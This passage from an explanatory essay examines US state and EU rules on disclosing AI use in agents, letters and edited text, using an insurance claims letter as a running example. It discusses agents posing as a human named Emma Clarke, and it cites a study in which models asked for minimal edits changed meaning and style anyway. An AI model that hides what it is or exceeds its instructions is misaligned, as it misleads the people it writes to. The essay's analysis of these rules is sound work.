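Utah's 2025 changes added a safe harbour. The state will not take action over a missing disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. The phrase "artificial intelligence assistant" is enough. A business can therefore avoid fines of up to $2,500 per violation by having its agent always identify itself this way, without relying on the agent to recognise every way of asking whether it is an AI. Under Utah's consumer laws, a business also cannot defend a false statement, such as a misstated price,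 on the grounds that AI made it.

### Colorado's notice about decisions

Colorado's 2024 law would have required businesses to tell consumers they were interacting with AI even when no important decision was involved. Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates criticised the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement.

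The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the interaction notice. It requires notice when an automated system materially influences a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or an insurance claim. Marketing and "communication of decisions" do not count, so Emma's standard offer needs no notice. If the agent had also assessed the homeowner and set an individual premium, the insurer might have had to give notice for the pricing decision.

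This law fits the claims letter better. The agent recommended 5,500 euros, or dollars in Colorado, and its figure shaped the outcome even though a handler approved it. The law would require a notice before the decision, which could be a prominent public posting, and a plain description of the AI's role within 30 days of the reduced payout. The claimant could then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the decision. If a handler had worked out the figure and used AI only to phrase the letter, Colorado would require none of this.

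Colorado's law may not help this claimant much. It generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law may do more for a patient or a job applicant, although it also has exemptions for much of healthcare. The attorney general enforces the law and must usually give a business 60 days to fix a breach that can be fixed.

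Colorado has also passed a law on conversational AI open to the public, again taking effect in January 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) includes a duty to tell users that the service is AI. This is the closest the state comes to a general disclosure duty, but it covers only systems that primarily simulate human conversation. The version that passed the House, published by the General Assembly, excluded tools designed mainly for shopping, customer support or customer service.

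### Companion chatbots

Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws respond mainly to the risk that people, especially children, become attached to a machine or confide in it about self-harm, so they combine notice with crisis procedures and protections for minors. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require notice even if nobody would be misled. An agent that sells insurance rarely creates the risks these laws address, and every state except Hawaii makes an exception for business chatbots. Hawaii's law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, which should also exclude most sales agents. California's exception covers chatbots used "solely" for purposes such as customer service,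 according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure* (2025). Georgia and Washington withdraw their exceptions if a service bot sustains a relationship or draws emotional responses. The insurer might lose the exception if, for example, Emma wrote every month to ask about the homeowner's dog.

### Workflows the laws miss

If the insurer's agent emails a plumber to arrange a repair, Maine's law does not apply, because the plumber is not dealing with the insurer as a consumer. Utah's everyday rule is also limited to consumer transactions, and AB 1609 exempts channels meant only for business-to-business communication. These rules also do not protect the restaurant host who takes a booking from a customer's agent, because they regulate businesses dealing with consumers, not consumers dealing with businesses. EU law covers both the plumber and the host. California's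 bot law could in principle protect people at work, but only if someone proves intent to deceive.

Another gap is messages that do not invite a conversation. Utah's definition covers AI "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer", and AB 1609's covers responses to user inputs, so neither fits a system that only sends delivery notices. Maine's "any other computer technology" is much wider, but the rule applies only if a consumer believes that they are "engaging with a human being", which suggests some kind of exchange.

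Human involvement can also take a workflow outside these laws. Utah's definition covers only output created "with limited or no human oversight", but doesn't specify how much oversight would put output outside it. A retailer's letter that an employee edited and approved would probably fall outside the definition. In Maine, the insurer could argue that the recipient of the original claims letter is engaging with a human, because the handler signed it and will answer the reply. That argument is fair if the handler checked the offer, but weak if the handler approved it without reading it.

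Only California's new law, AB 1609, depends on a company's size. An insurer with revenue of $400 million could run the same agent and would have no obligations under it.

### Should notice be automatic?

The argument for requiring notice only when people would otherwise be misled is that each notice then corrects a mistake. A chat window headed "Automated parcel tracker" hardly needs a separate AI notice, and people who see fewer pointless notices may pay more attention to the rest. This standard is also easier to defend under the First Amendment.

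A rule that requires notice only when people would otherwise be misled leaves the sender to guess what strangers will believe, and gives it a financial reason to guess that they won't be misled. A sales department that knows how far purchases fell in the sales-call experiment can easily convince itself that everyone recognises Emma as software. If notice is automatic, nobody has to guess, and an inspector only has to check for the label.

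California considered requiring automatic notice in 2025. *AB 410* would have required a bot to disclose that it is a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked and not try to mislead anyone about what it is. It would also have widened the definition of a bot to include accounts whose posts come from generative AI. A committee held the bill in August (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

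Neither Maine's rule nor the EU's requires a notice if AI involvement is obvious, and both require one if an agent poses as Emma Clarke. They differ mainly in doubtful cases, where an EU provider has to show that the AI was obvious, while in Maine someone has to show that the message could mislead. The EU's default seems better for agents that write like people, because the sender knows whether AI was involved and the recipient does not. Maine's standard is easier to defend for tools that nobody would expect to be human.

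A duty to answer when asked is too weak on its own but works well alongside a labelling rule, since people may miss the label. A company operating nationally could meet most of these rules by giving one clear notice at the start of every exchange and repeating it as the exchange continues. Some companies will do this to save on legal advice, but others will decide against it because they expect to lose more in sales than they would save.

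### Federal rules on deception and phone calls

Federal law does not generally require companies to tell people they are interacting with AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The sales-call experiment is fairly strong evidence that hiding a chatbot can be material. A false human name is easier to challenge than silence because it is a positive statement. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states, so FTC action is a greater risk for a retailer using Emma than for an insurer.

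In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that AI-generated voices in phone calls count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. A business therefore generally needs consent before using an AI voice to call someone's mobile phone, and the consent must be written if the business is selling something. The call must also name the business responsible for it at the start. These rules don't require the business to disclose that the voice is AI, but the FCC proposed such a requirement later that year.

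The consent rule covers calls that a business makes, so it does not apply if the claimant phones the insurer and a voice agent answers. It also does not cover calls to a restaurant's ordinary business landline. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 Act, so a judge could decide that a conversational AI voice differs from the recorded messages Congress had in mind.

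### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws but has so far left these in place. *US state AI laws* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor GLACIS, updated in June, lists a December 2025 executive order, a Justice Department task force for AI litigation and a March 2026 White House proposal. It notes that none of these overrides a state law, since only Congress or a court can do that. In September, Tobey and colleagues reported that Congress was still considering several AI and chatbot proposals. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), AI executives met the president at the end of that month to endorse self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding on the state's latest bills.

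Colorado has faced the most direct pressure. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department filed its own complaint, which also challenged the disclosure requirements. A federal court then paused enforcement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) stresses that the court did so because the state was likely to replace the law, and that it did not rule on the merits. As the title indicates, the replacement did not satisfy the FTC. The court's order also covers replacement legislation, and Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May that the new law would start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI won a further injunction. Colorado's attorney general has continued to prepare for that date, publishing proposed rules in August and taking comments until 26 October.

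## AI writing versus AI editing: how much involvement counts

Colorado's new law will treat AI that works out a payout differently from AI that only phrases the letter. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes generating text from editing it. Article 50(2) requires providers to build a machine-readable mark into the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or alter, and to give people a way to detect it, with exceptions for light editing. The duty covers private letters as well as published text, so it applies to the agent's draft of the claims letter even if the handler's review means the claimant needs no interaction notice.

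### Where editing ends

The European Commission says that a system generates content when it makes new material, for instance from a prompt, and manipulates content when it alters something that already exists. Both require a mark, and so does text that mixes AI's words with a person's. Apart from an exception for criminal investigations, a system escapes the duty in two cases:

- It only helps with "standard editing", which means preparing existing content for publication or distribution through small changes to grammar, readability, quality or format, without generating anything new.
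- It does not substantially alter the input that the deployer supplied, or the meaning of that input.

Under both exceptions, the Commission looks at whether the change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". The exceptions apply to each use of a system, so a general chatbot has to mark a summary but can leave a corrected comma unmarked. The provider needs software that can distinguish the two, and a cautious provider might find it easier to mark everything. Detection tools could then report a letter as AI-made even if a person wrote it alone and used AI only to fix the spelling.

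A grammar fix doesn't change the claims in a text, but an AI that summarizes the text chooses which claims to leave out. If the claimant's email mentions photographs of the floor and the agent's summary doesn't, the handler may cut the payout without knowing the photographs exist. A rewrite that changes the meaning carries the same risk, and the Commission lists both summaries and rewrites of this kind as needing a mark.

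It is less clear whether a change in style alone needs a mark. The Commission exempts "minor stylistic polishing" only if it does not change the style, which is nearly a contradiction. Its example of a rewrite that needs a mark changes "style, structure and meaning" together. If AI makes a blunt letter courteous but keeps every fact, the letter would seem to need a mark under the general definition but not under the example.

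AI models also tend to change more than users ask them to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models for several kinds of revision to 86 student essays on self-driving cars, all written in 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready. A model asked for a grammar edit wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have prompted some content changes, and newer models may be more careful. But a provider cannot assume that its system did only standard editing just because the user clicked "fix grammar".

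### Code, reasoning and browser actions

The marking duty exists to help people recognise AI-made content, so the European Commission exempts material that people are not meant to read or act on. The exemption covers much of what an agent produces during a task. The insurer's agent may reason about the exclusion clause, open a web page and send data to another program, and none of that needs a mark, but the letter does because a person will read it. The Commission does not explain whether reasoning stays exempt if the product displays it, for example to a handler who wants to know why the agent chose 5,500 euros.

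Source code is outside the rule because it is written for a computer to run. The exemption extends to comments that form part of the code, but a separate user manual is treated differently. William Fry's *Part 1* (2026), written about the draft guidelines, concluded that documentation and explanatory text from the same system would probably still need marks.

The Commission also excludes single words, captions and labels, as well as internal tools that extract and arrange data without summarising it. The insurer's agent can therefore copy the date, address and sum from the claimant's email into a form without a mark, but a paragraph summarising the email would normally need one. The exemption for business outputs that stay inside a company covers only strictly technical ones, so it probably doesn't cover a summary of a burst pipe claim.

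### The problem of translation

The final guidelines exempt translations from marking, even though a translation changes nearly every word of a text. Covington listed translations among the substantive changes that needed marks under the May draft, and Conventus Law pointed out that the draft covered even tools that only translate. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) counts this reversal among the material changes in the final text.

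The exemption makes sense if a translation preserves the meaning, but not all translations do. The German word "eventuell" means "possibly". If it were translated as "eventually", a claimant would read that the insurer was going to cut the payment when it only might.

Another part of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with this exemption. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives a human-reviewed, AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that qualifies for this exception. Since a text needs an exception only if the rule would otherwise apply to it, the example implies that a newspaper publishing an unreviewed AI translation of an article about a town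 council must label it, even though the translation tool does not have to mark it.

The Act's wording allows this result, because the editing exceptions appear in Article 50(2) and Article 50(4) has no equivalent. But the same reasoning would require a label on an unreviewed article whose only AI involvement was a spellchecker, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. Perhaps "manipulated" in Article 50(4) implicitly excludes light editing, and the Commission chose a poor example.

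The stricter reading has some merit for translations, since most of their readers cannot check the original. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a publisher would be wise either to label AI translations or to have someone who knows both languages review them.

### One paragraph in four workflows

Suppose the handler writes a paragraph of the claims letter without the agent, in a hurry:

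> We have looked at you're claim for the burst pipe. The policy usualy does not cover worn flooring so we may have to reduce the payment for the hall. If you have photos of the floor from before the leak please send them and we will look again.

An AI tool then polishes it:

> We have looked at your claim for the burst pipe. The policy usually does not cover worn flooring, so we may have to reduce the payment for the hall. If you have photos of the floor from before the leak, please send them and we will look again.

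The tool corrected two spellings and added two commas. This is standard editing, so the provider does not have to mark it. The answer would be less clear if the tool had also replaced "we will look again" with "we would be pleased to reconsider our assessment", which makes the same promise in a different style.

In the original workflow, the agent writes first and the handler edits. The agent might produce this:

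> Thank you for contacting us about your claim. After careful review, we found that your policy excludes worn flooring. We are pleased to offer a settlement of 5,500 euros.

The handler changes it to this:

> I am sorry about the damage to your home. Your policy excludes worn flooring, so we can offer you 5,500 euros.

The agent generated new text from the claim file, so its provider must ensure that the draft carries a mark. The handler's edits don't change this, because the exceptions concern what the AI does to its input, and the handler edits afterwards. It is less clear whether the finished letter still counts as AI text. Most of the sentences are now the handler's, but the exclusion and the sum are still the agent's, and the guidelines on marking set no point at which human rewriting turns AI text into human text. The provider has met its obligation once it has marked the draft, though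 the mark may be lost when the handler retypes the text.

A handler could also decide everything and leave the writing to AI:

> - worn floor excluded
> - offer 5,500
> - photos could change this

The AI expands these notes:

> Your policy covers damage from burst pipes but excludes flooring that was already worn. We can therefore offer you 5,500 euros. If you send us photographs within 14 days showing the floor in good condition before the leak, we will review our offer.

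The letter needs a mark because the AI invented a 14-day deadline and added a statement about what the policy covers. If the AI had only joined the three notes into sentences, the case would be closer, because the provider could argue that the input kept its meaning and the second exception applied. But the AI would still have changed the format and style, which the Commission also considers, so notes turned into a formal letter would probably need a mark too.

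The last workflow begins with the polished version of the handler's own paragraph. Three further AI edits follow, each of them small.

| Instruction to the AI | Wording before | Wording after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove filler words | The policy usually does not cover worn flooring | The policy does not cover worn flooring |
| Be more direct | so we may have to reduce the payment for the hall | so we have to reduce the payment for the hall |
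| Make it shorter | please send them and we will look again | please send them |

The paragraph now reads:

> We have looked at your claim for the burst pipe. The policy does not cover worn flooring, so we have to reduce the payment for the hall. If you have photos of the floor from before the leak, please send them.

The AI removed seven of the paragraph's 48 words and added none. The handler had given a provisional view and promised to reconsider it, but the claimant received what looks like a final decision. A strict regulator could say that removing "may" alone changed the meaning. A more lenient one could treat each edit as minor, and the guidelines have no rule for judging the edits' combined effect.

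Whether the claimant's letter needs a mark may depend on how the insurer has divided the work, even though the final text is the same. If one agent makes all three edits in a single run, the intermediate versions are only processing steps, so the fair comparison is between the handler's paragraph and the final one. That change is substantial enough to need a mark. If three separate tools make one edit each, each provider can compare its output with the text its own tool received, and perhaps none of them has to mark anything.

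The insurer could ask another AI model to check that edits preserve the meaning, but such checks can fail in cases like this one. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of modality, frequency or precision in passages on 80 topics, similar to the loss of "may" or "usually" here. Four models then judged whether the meaning had survived. They wrongly approved the change 23.3 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also changed. A short checklist of the passage's commitments reduced these wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. For the claims letter, the checklist could cover how certain the exclusion is, whether the decision is final and what the insurer has promised to do.

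### Graded labels and contribution statements

A plain "made with AI" label would apply equally to the agent's draft and the expanded notes, although the handler made every decision in the notes and few in the draft. Regulators, journals and software projects have all tried to be more precise.

The first draft of the EU's code of practice on labelling, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), set out two grades of AI involvement. "Fully AI-generated" content was made by AI alone, while "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work in ways that affected its substance. The second grade covered rewrites, summaries and "seemingly small AI-alterations" that change the context, such as removing background noise so that an interviewee appears to be somewhere else. The second draft dropped both grades, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of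 Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) announced.

A similar distinction returns in the European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, which offers three optional icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content, and one for human-made content that AI has partly modified. If the insurer published the agent's draft after the handler edited it, neither of the last two would fit, because the text would not be fully AI-generated and would not have started as human-made content. That leaves the basic icon, which shows that AI was involved but not how much. The expanded notes are also hard to classify, because the definition of "fully AI-generated" allows for human prompting, and three bullet points could count as a prompt or as the handler's own content.

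Scientific publishers classify uses of AI by activity. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' trade association STM, lists nine classes. One covers language correction, and another covers drafting, which includes summaries and significant expansion or rewriting. Translation has its own class, which avoids the question of whether it counts as editing. STM's earlier guidelines advised that authors need not disclose language correction, and Saver writes in *Classifying AI use in writing for publication* that most journals now require disclosure of anything beyond basic spelling and grammar. Practice still varies between fields and regions. Knowledgespeak's *Global Reporting Standard for AI disclosure in research consultation opens* reports that STM is working with three research bodies on a common standard.

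Under this scheme, the polished paragraph is language correction, and both the agent's draft and the expanded notes are drafting. The chain of small edits would probably pass as language correction, which shows the weakness of classifying by what the author asked the tool to do. Another weakness is that authors would declare drafting whether they generated one paragraph or the whole manuscript, unless the journal asks for more detail, such as the prompts.

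Programmers have developed their own disclosure rules, although EU law does not require marks on code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, the contributor policy for the operating system's core, forbids AI agents to sign off on code. A person must review all AI-generated code, sign off on it and take full responsibility for it. AI-assisted contributions should also carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and the model version. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the developer who proposed writing down these rules did not commit to enforcing them.

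Within months, developers were arguing about how much detail was useful. In July 2026, Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed a tag as short as "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still prompt reviewers to look carefully. The version that Jonathan Corbet then circulated, Brauner (2026), *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before accepting contributions.

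The shorter tag seems sufficient for a reviewer who will read the code anyway. It would be less useful to someone who later finds a fault in one model's code and wants to find that model's other contributions. Neither version of the tag shows whether the AI completed one line or wrote the whole contribution. The signature is probably the stronger part of the kernel's policy, because it gives a named person a reason to read the code.

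### Whether anyone can check

A reader who doubts a contribution statement might run the text through a detector. Detectors can now distinguish AI writing from AI polishing quite well in some settings. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific text, labeled 90% to 100% of AI-written peer reviews as AI-generated, but at most 3% of reviews that a person wrote and AI polished. Its demonstration version puts polished text and human text in the same category, so it cannot confirm that an author used AI only for polishing.

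Detection can be much less accurate in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Alobaid and Alotaibi, 2025) reports that the accuracy of the best commercial detector tested fell from 92% to 12% on human-written articles that certain models had slightly polished. An author who honestly declared light editing could therefore be wrongly suspected of hiding heavier AI use.

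Measuring the amount of AI editing is harder still. *MixDetect* (2026) notes that conventional detectors cannot do it, and that newer ones give a single class or score for a whole text. Its own method tries to locate AI edits word by word. Even a perfect version would show only who chose the words, not who made the decisions. It would attribute most of the expanded notes to AI, though the handler set the terms, and none of the remaining words in the shortened letter, because the AI only deleted words.

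Percentages have the same flaw. Saying that AI wrote 0% of the shortened letter would be true by word count, but it would hide the change that matters most to the claimant. There is also no agreed way to calculate them. If AI writes a sentence and the handler replaces half the words, the AI's share could be 50% if measured by words or 100% if measured by ideas.

Records of the work are a better basis for checking. In another part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues let 55 people use a chatbot while writing an essay and recorded every exchange. Participants counted as light users if they reported generating less than 40% of the text with AI and the researchers confirmed this by comparing the essay with the chat. The researchers could do this because the chatbot was part of the study. A log would miss anything a writer pasted in from a tool outside the recorded workflow.

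An agentic workflow is easier to record than a person's typing, because software already passes the text from step to step. The insurer could keep the original input, each instruction, each AI output and each change by a person. An auditor could then compare the handler's first paragraph with the letter that went out and see that the promise to look again had disappeared. The auditor could also see that a handler approved a draft after four seconds, but couldn't tell from a longer review time whether the handler had thought about the sum.

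EU law does not require such a log for marking purposes. The European Commission says that providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed, and that any marking method must respect data protection law. Claims files contain personal details, so the insurer would have to limit who can see the log and how long it is kept.

Claimants will not normally see the log either, so they still depend on the letter. "AI wrote this letter from our claims handler's notes" would be more useful to them than a percentage, and an auditor with access to the log could check whether it was true. But the insurer controls the log and could alter it after a complaint, so the auditor would also need a copy or a record of changes that the insurer cannot rewrite.

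## Human review: whether a person's edit ends the duty

In the claims letter, the handler changes two sentences and approves the rest. Several disclosure rules don't require telling the recipient about the AI if a person has reviewed its work, regardless of how much that person changed. A handler who confirms the 5,500 euros against the policy has reviewed the letter even if they leave every word alone, but one who only rewrites the greeting without opening the policy has not.

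| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do | Is disclosure still due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU interaction notice | Exchanges with an AI system | Properly review and send the reply, as the recipient's main contact | No |
| EU label on text | Published text on matters of public interest | Examine the substance and check the facts, with someone holding editorial responsibility | No |
| California's AB 3030 | AI-written messages about a patient's health | Read and review the message, as a licensed or certified provider | No |
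| California's SB 574 | Documents that lawyers submit to court | Take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output, and personally verify every citation | Yes |

Review has no effect on the EU's machine-readable mark, which the agent's draft needs however carefully the handler checks it.

### Replies that a person reviews and sends

The European Commission's guidelines waive the interaction notice for AI replies "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors". If the handler approves the first letter but the agent answers the claimant's questions about it, the handler is probably not the main interlocutor. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies still need disclosure unless they meet all these conditions.

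The guidelines do not define "properly". Their definition of review for published text is an obvious model, although a court might accept a less thorough review for a routine letter.

The duty to give notice falls on the agent's provider, but the insurer's handlers review the drafts, and the provider cannot see whether they read them. A cautious provider would have the agent label every message by default and drop the label only when a handler opens the draft and sends it, although the provider still would not know whether the handler had read it.

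### Published text on matters of public interest

The EU's rule on published text defines review in much more detail. Text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Private business letters and internal company pages do not count, so the claims letter never needs this label. The rule also applies only to text that informs the public about a matter such as politics, public health, environmental protection or consumer safety.

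Suppose the insurer's agent writes an article for the company's website about flood risk in a river town. The insurer can leave off the label if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the article's substance, including at least checking its facts. An editor's control also counts if the editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that authority. Even a careful read by a marketing assistant who knows nothing about floods would probably not qualify.

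The European Commission does not accept spelling checks, quick approvals, automated reviews or the mere existence of an editorial policy as sufficient human review. For example, an AI-written article still needs a label if a second AI system reviews and edits it and a human editor then briefly checks the grammar. An AI-written safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it and the responsible agency takes responsibility for it.

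The exception also requires a person or organisation to hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. Under the guidelines, the responsible party's identity and contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information. A reader who spots an error in the flood article can then contact that party, even though the article doesn't disclose that AI wrote it.

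### AI changes after approval

The exception for published text no longer applies if an AI tool makes a substantive change after a person signs off. Suppose an insurer has an expert approve the sentence "Homes on Mill Lane have flooded twice since 2010", and an AI tool then shortens it for social media to "Homes on Mill Lane flood often". The expert never approved the second claim, so the insurer must label the post or have someone review it again.

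The guidelines are not quite consistent about how large a change voids the exception. They first refer to any AI that modifies, supplements or reformulates approved text, and then to a "substantive" intervention. Correcting a comma after approval is probably harmless, but a new headline may not be, since it can change what readers take from an article.

In agentic workflows, AI tools often change a text after an expert has approved it, because the easiest place to add a tool that shortens, translates or personalises text is just before publication. A company can prevent this by having ordinary software compare the approved text with the outgoing text and block anything that differs. It could also run the AI tools before the review, but an expert who has to approve an article, three social media posts and five translations will need much more time.

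Neither the guidance on interaction notices nor AB 3030 has a rule about changes made after human review. But a doctor who approved one version of a message has not read and reviewed the version that AI rewrote afterwards, so the duty to disclose should still apply.

### Messages to patients in California

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills.

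The statute does not specify what review involves or mention checking the facts or the patient's record. A nurse who reads a draft and presses "send" could reasonably claim the exemption. In the EU, an article about a town council therefore has to pass a more demanding review, at least on paper, than a message about a scan does in California. One justification is that a licensed provider already answers to a licensing board and can be sued for malpractice, whereas anyone can publish an article.

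California enacted another health care law, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), borrows definitions from the section that AB 3030 created but does not amend that section. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) says the law prohibits AI-written patient messages that lack a disclaimer and contact instructions, but the enacted text contains no such prohibition. The legislature's digest mentions the disclaimer rule only as existing law, which GovBuddy probably mistook for part of the bill. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which covers the July version, also treats AB 3030 as a separate law.

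AB 3030 therefore remains unchanged, including its exemption for reviewed messages. But AB 1979 limits what clinics can send unreviewed, because it forbids them to let AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. If an agent diagnosed shingles from a patient's description and sent the diagnosis with a disclaimer, the message would break AB 1979 even though it satisfied AB 3030. The Medical Board of California considers that AI already could not lawfully practise medicine, so the new law partly makes an existing limit explicit. Clinics may still send reminders and automated messages about updates to a patient's record, as long as these involve no professional judgement.

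AB 1979 also requires clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. The versions in CalMatters show that an earlier draft would have required the professional to exercise that judgment when approving a decision. The final wording is weaker because a professional can retain the ability to disagree with the software but never do so.

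### Court filings, where checking is not enough

SB 574, which became law on the same day as AB 1979, bars California lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors, and must also disclose its use "for all documents submitted to the court". The law makes no exception for lawyers who have checked everything.

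This duty is easy to miss because the digest at the top of the bill leaves it out, as does the law firm Wiley's summary, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026). But California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026) reports it.

A separate provision prohibits court papers from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied it. Earlier versions said "personally read and verified", so the final wording may allow a lawyer to confirm in a database that a case exists without reading it, even though a real case may not support the argument. If a paper breaks this rule, the lawyer generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct it before the other side can ask the court for sanctions.

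The disclosure duty has no exception for light editing, so a lawyer who used a chatbot only to fix the grammar of a brief would apparently have to disclose it. The duty also doesn't specify what the disclosure must contain. If most lawyers come to use AI, most briefs will carry the same sentence and judges will learn little from it. A statement that AI found the cases and that a named lawyer read each one would be more useful.

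The law is more lenient toward judges. An earlier version would have required them to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in preparing a ruling, but the enacted law only directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard on the subject. This law therefore gives parties no right to learn whether AI helped write a judgment, although the judge will learn that AI helped write a party's brief.

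A California employment bill, SB 947, also combines human review with notice. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone would need a person to corroborate the system's output, and would still have to notify the employee (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). As of mid-September, the governor had not signed the bill.

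### The argument that review should end the duty

The case for the EU exceptions and AB 3030 rests on three premises:

1. The reviewer really checks the text.
2. Checking makes the text as accurate as a person's own work and makes someone responsible for it.
3. The recipient loses nothing else of value by not knowing about the AI.

If all three hold, the recipient would learn from a notice only that the sender used a writing tool. The notice would also have a drawback, since patients in the study by Cavalier and colleagues were slightly less satisfied with replies attributed to AI. Exempting reviewed text spares careful senders this drawback and gives all senders a reason to review.

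The argument that a person's edit ends the duty to disclose is strongest when the reviewer knows the subject, has the documents at hand and will answer any reply. If a doctor reads an AI draft about a patient she saw that morning, corrects the dose and signs the draft, she has done nearly everything she would have done without the AI.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Experiments cast doubt on the premise that reviewers really check AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients in a simulated inbox with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one addressed all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All of these messages would have qualified for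 AB 3030's exemption if reading a draft before sending it counts as review.

The study was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients, but a simulation also removes some pressures, such as a full waiting room. The result fits with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The Medical Board of California reports that, in support of AB 1979, the bill's author cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. That experiment tested diagnosis, not messages, and the researchers biased the model on purpose. It shows that trained people can do worse with a bad suggestion than with none, which human review is supposed to prevent.

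Evidence from working clinics is more mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and finds that, in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they did use. This is reassuring, since people who discard or rewrite most drafts are not approving them blindly. But the review also finds that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the editing may have been cutting, and a doctor can shorten a message without noticing that it names the wrong drug.

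More recently, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) described what it called the first large-scale study of a patient portal with AI-drafted replies. The drafts introduced errors and unnecessary details, which gave doctors more to edit. Errors evidently persist, and removing them takes up the time the drafts were meant to save.

Reviewers cannot rely on style to tell whether an AI wrote a draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals correctly identified GPT-3.5's replies 73% of the time and doctors' replies 50% of the time. This strengthens the case for telling the handler which drafts the agent wrote, even where the claimant gets no label.

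Lawyers have stronger reasons than most people to check AI output, since they sign their filings and courts can punish them. Even so, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) refers to "a steady stream of cases" in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI errors. These cases show that a signature and the threat of sanctions are not always enough to ensure proper checking. They can't show how often lawyers do check properly, because nobody reports a brief whose citations are all real.

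### What a reviewer can do with 200 drafts a day

Some of these failures may be due more to lack of time than to bias. Suppose the insurer gives each handler 200 drafts to approve in an eight-hour day. That leaves 144 seconds per draft, with no breaks. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so reading a 150-word letter and a claimant's email of the same length takes 75 seconds. The handler has 69 seconds left to open the policy, find the exclusion clause, check the sum, correct the letter and approve it. If the handler also answers the phone for half the day, the time per draft falls to 72 seconds, which is too short to read both the letter and the email.

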